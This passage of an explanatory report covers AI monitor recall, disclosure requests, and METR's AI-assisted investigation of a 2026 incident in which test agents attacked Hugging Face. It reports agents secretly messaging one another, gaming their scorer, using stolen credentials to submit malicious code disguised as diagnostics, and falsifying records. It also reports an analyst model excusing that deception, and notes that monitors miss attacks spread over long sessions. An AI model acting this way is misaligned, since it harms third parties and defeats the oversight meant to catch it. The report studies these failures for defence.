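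GovAI also finds that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. In the invented system, the equivalent would be publishing the probes' 95% without the 77%.

Companies increasingly use these figures as evidence about the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways it measures alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. If a monitor's recall is unknown, the company may fail to stop an incident and may also wrongly conclude that its model rarely misbehaves.

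### What outsiders ask developers to publish

GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about how they review internal agents' transcripts after the fact. It thinks they have published too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. GovAI makes five recommendations, and although none specifically calls for results by transcript length, following some of them could reveal a weakness on long transcripts.

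| What GovAI asks for | Would it reveal a weakness on very long transcripts? |
|---|---|
| The share of model outputs that monitors cover, for each type of deployment | Only if the monitors skip or cut off long transcripts and the company counts this as missing coverage |
| The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Yes, if the company reports it separately for each length |
| The share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate | Partly, since it could show that reviewers fail to recognise long cases |
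| The time between an attack and its detection | Not directly, because an attack that nobody detects has no detection time |
| Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones | Yes, if they are as long as real sessions and some have scattered evidence |

The breakdown by length matters because long sessions are a small share of traffic and barely affect overall recall. Suppose 2% of sessions exceed 500,000 tokens, and the system catches 95% of attacks in shorter sessions but only 20% in these. If the synthetic attacks have the same mix of lengths as real traffic, overall recall is 93.5%, but an agent that waited for a long session before misbehaving would be caught only 20% of the time.

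Even if a company publishes more figures, it still controls the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees and should work inside the company during development. Apollo notes that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. It also says that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company reacts to an alarm, as on the model itself. Apollo would benefit if companies agreed, because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator and offers its own monitoring product.

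The argument for giving evaluators employee-level access is still strong for long transcripts. An outsider can pad transcripts and run them through a public model, but can't see the company's prompts, thresholds or later filters. An evaluator with employee-level access could send the same 100 attacks through the complete system at 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, with the evidence in one place for half of them and scattered for the other half, and count how many reach a person. With this sample size, a fall in overall recall from 77% to 60% would be too large to attribute to chance.

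## Using AI analysts to investigate thousands of transcripts

Routine monitoring checks whether an agent misbehaved. After a serious incident, investigators already know that one did, and need to find out how it happened, which agents took part and why. The answers may be spread over hundreds of transcripts. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, shows how well AI models can do this work and where they go wrong.

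### The material and the time available

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used these messages, mostly to look for ways to fool the program that scored them. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

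Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would get through about five million tokens, or perhaps two transcripts.

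The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of API credits from OpenAI. By the last visit, they could process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the whole collection once in 13 minutes if the transcripts averaged four million tokens. But each AI analyst saw only a tiny fraction of the data, as Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, points out. At that average length, an analyst with a one-million-token window could hold only about 1/5,000 of the collection at a time.

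### How the analysts divided the work

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full collection, each searching for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to alert a human. GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript one context window at a time, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A second analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It sometimes sent sub-agents back to the transcripts with questions, and then it wrote a report for the investigators.

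Because the first stage is a form of chunked reading, the second analyst may never see an entry that looks unimportant within its own window.

The reports were also too long to check properly. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page, not counting the time needed to check claims against the transcripts. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

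### What the analysts got wrong

METR describes a range of errors but does not sort them by cause, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Error | Most likely kind |
|---|---|
| An analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. | Retrieval |
| An analyst described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. | Integration |
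| A classifier often confused attempts to fool the scoring program with attempts to alter transcripts. | Integration |
| Reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. | Judgement |
| Analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. | Judgement |

The two integration errors required an analyst to combine many entries, either to compare whole collections or to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. Agents had also falsified small parts of some records. A search for these falsifications missed several cases, probably because the analysts struggled to follow programs running in the background.

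Some results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Each figure could be right for its own definition, but readers would get very different impressions of the agents if they saw only one or only the other.

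Greenblatt adds that the analysts' explanations were often overconfident. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the students who missed contradictions but felt they had understood the text.

The investigators learned some things late because their data was incomplete, not because the AI analysts missed them. The team discovered only on its third visit that one agent had coordinated a large share of the cheating research. Before then, the team had worked with about 285 transcripts, which held only about 30% of the relevant activity, so better reading could not have recovered the rest.

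### A misleading account of a malicious code change

One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository as a draft pull request. It described the change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", as though it were a harmless test of the system that builds and checks the code.

An AI analyst picked out and wrote up this case, but did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analyst review it. That analyst replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board" (the agents' own message board) and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

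A reviewer could have avoided the mistake by answering four factual questions before reaching a verdict:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the agent have a right to use the credentials? | No, they were stolen. |
| Was the code harmless? | No, it was malicious. |
| Did the description match the code? | No, it presented the code as a temporary test. |
| Who is known to have approved the change? | Other agents on the board, who had no authority over Hugging Face's code. |

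The owner's possible approval is a weak excuse, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had no obvious reason to use stolen credentials or disguise the change.

The first analyst found the pull request and the second found the approval, so retrieval was not the problem. The second analyst also connected the two. It mainly erred in judgement, by treating the attackers' approval of one another as a reason for leniency. It may also have failed to integrate the evidence, if it never connected the approval with who had given it.

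This kind of error can distort general conclusions as well as single cases. METR reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to evade detection by humans. That finding rests largely on sweeps by the same model, and a model that describes a disguised attack too favorably may also overlook other attempts to deceive people. METR warns that this may make its examples too charitable.

METR saw no sign that either analyst had lied, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Hugging Face used another developer's model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, for its own investigation, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Using a different developer's model makes the analyst less likely to share the attacker's habits of reasoning, though it doesn't guarantee an accurate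 account.

### How the investigators checked the work

To check whether their transcripts covered most of the incident, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analyst search for the exact action that produced each one. The analyst found the action for 93 messages and matched another six to an agent without finding the action. It found no author in the collection for the remaining message.

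METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because if 5% of messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message about 4% of the time. The transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that they captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

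In an earlier version of the same check, run on the smaller collection, the analyst traced only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. The first search had therefore missed half of the authors it could have found, so a failed search was weak evidence that a transcript was missing. Even so, the check showed that most of the activity was outside the collection, and OpenAI then provided a much larger one.

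The investigators also had to put events from different transcripts in order, although individual actions had no recorded times. They used moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance by running a clock command, and estimated the rest from those. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160, they would place entry 120 at 14:10.

To test this method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered places where estimation is easy. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the investigators had already found a time in the transcript, and it was correct to within a few seconds. Their estimates for the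 other ten were correct to within a few minutes. Errors of a few minutes hardly affect a chart of activity by the hour, but they could reverse the apparent order in which two agents made the same discovery.

Finally, the investigators read many of the messages and some parts of the transcripts themselves. This worked best when a sweep returned few results. The search for agents that had considered alerting humans produced only ten hits, so a person could read them all, and three to six were real. However, the AI analysts had chosen most of the passages the investigators read. Reading those passages can reveal a false claim but is much less likely to reveal an important event that the analysts left out.

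### What people could have done better

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written clearer, better-calibrated reports. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Both statements are plausible. Three people could not have read the whole collection in six days. Without AI analysts, they could have read only very few transcripts carefully, and could easily have missed how the agents worked together. With the analysts' help, the investigators reconstructed the main events and described the agents' motives, though METR is less confident in the result than it would be for a simpler incident.

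Albergotti takes the investigation as evidence that using AI to counter AI falls short. That is fair if the aim is an account people can rely on without checking it, but too harsh if the aim is to find out far more than people could alone. Greenblatt worries that agents' ability to pursue large, harmful projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what they are doing, even with AI help. The agents in this case at least reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, which future ones may not do. One incident can't establish a trend, but this one shows that an AI analyst about as capable as the agents it studies may still struggle to explain what they did.

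### Transect's timeline

A person can check an AI analyst's claim more easily if it links directly to the relevant part of the transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute released for this purpose in October 2026. The tool turns the record of a long run into a timeline where a reviewer can trace any event or label to its source.

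The timeline is measured in turns, one for each output from the main agent, so it shows the order of events but not the time between them. To fill it, the tool uses ordinary programs to extract recorded facts, such as when a person sent the agent a message or when the software summarised the agent's context. Language models then label what the agent was doing, using categories and definitions that the user sets beforehand. Setting the definitions in advance makes it harder to change a result afterwards by loosening or tightening the criteria, and anyone can inspect the definitions later.

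Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a run of nearly 13 million tokens. In that run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and delegated work 79 times to sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens.

With everything on one timeline, a reviewer can quickly see that the run began with a long technical setup, during which the human operator sent many messages, mostly to sort out permissions. The delay may therefore reflect the test environment more than how the agent prefers to work. The timeline helps with integration by bringing together two facts that could be hundreds of pages apart in the raw transcript.

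Users can also add their own programs. In the demonstration, one program found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. A similar program could follow the hotel company's batch-04 from the guest table to account 9026. But opening a file doesn't prove that an agent used its contents, and the purpose remained unclear in 558 of the 922 cases.

To show how stable the labels were, Pilditch and colleagues had Opus 4.7 label each output five times. The timeline shows the disagreement for each output, which is the share of the ten possible pairs of labels that differ. For example, if four labels are "debugging" and one is "reflecting", four of the ten pairs differ, so the disagreement is 40%. All five labels for the type of research activity matched for 82% of outputs.

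Agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If it excused the malicious pull request for the same reason every time, it would produce five matching labels, all wrong. In this demonstration, the same model did the work and labelled it. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that only an independent standard, such as labels from human experts, could show whether the model's labels are correct.

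A missing label is also weak evidence that something didn't happen. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", but the agent may have come up with ideas more often than that. Both outputs involved new theoretical results for a method the agent had already proposed, so it presumably thought of the method earlier, under a different label or in reasoning the transcript does not contain. Each output received only one main label, so a brief idea in the middle of other work could easily go unlabelled.

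The demonstration covers a single run and does not measure whether reviewers find more errors with Transect than without it. It does show how to make AI-written findings easier to check. The tool would have led a reviewer to the malicious pull request in one step, but the reviewer would still have had to recognise that the analyst's excuse was bad.

### A procedure for checking AI-written findings

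The following steps combine METR's checks and Transect's links with a few additions aimed at the errors described above. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. **Count the input.** Have a program compare the transcripts and entries that the analysts processed with those that exist. This would catch a chart that left out a large amount of data.
2. **Test whether the collection is complete.** Draw random events from a separate record, such as a message log, and trace them to the transcripts. Have a person or a second search follow up the failures.
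3. **Test the search on known cases.** Keep back some examples that people have already confirmed, and see how many the analysts find without being told about them.
4. **Require a source for every factual claim.** The analyst should give the transcript and entry number, and a program should confirm that any quotation appears there.
5. **Separate the facts from the verdict.** The first analyst should list what the agent did, who had authorised it and how the agent described it. A person or a model from another developer should then judge the conduct without seeing the first analyst's opinion.
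6. **Read the originals.** People should read the entries behind every claim on which a main conclusion depends, along with enough of the surrounding text to understand them. They should also read a random sample of the other findings and of the material that the analysts set aside.
7. **Say what people checked.** The final report should distinguish claims that a person confirmed from those that rest on an analyst's word.

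The fourth step takes little work, but its value is easy to overestimate. Every quotation about the pull request could have been accurate and the verdict still wrong, so in the fifth step someone else makes the judgement.

Checking a larger random sample of findings puts a tighter limit on how many of the rest could be wrong. Suppose the analysts produce 300 findings, and the main conclusions depend on ten of them. A person reads the evidence for those ten and for 30 of the others, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. Up to about 10% of the rest could still be wrong. Checking 60 instead of 30, also without finding mistakes, would lower that figure to about 5%. At an hour for each main finding and ten minutes for each of the 60, the work would take 20 hours, although findings that need a lot of surrounding context would take longer.

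For rare events, a random sample of discarded material has the same weakness as an audit of ordinary traffic. The known cases in the third step are a better test, provided they are as long and scattered as the misconduct the investigators are looking for.
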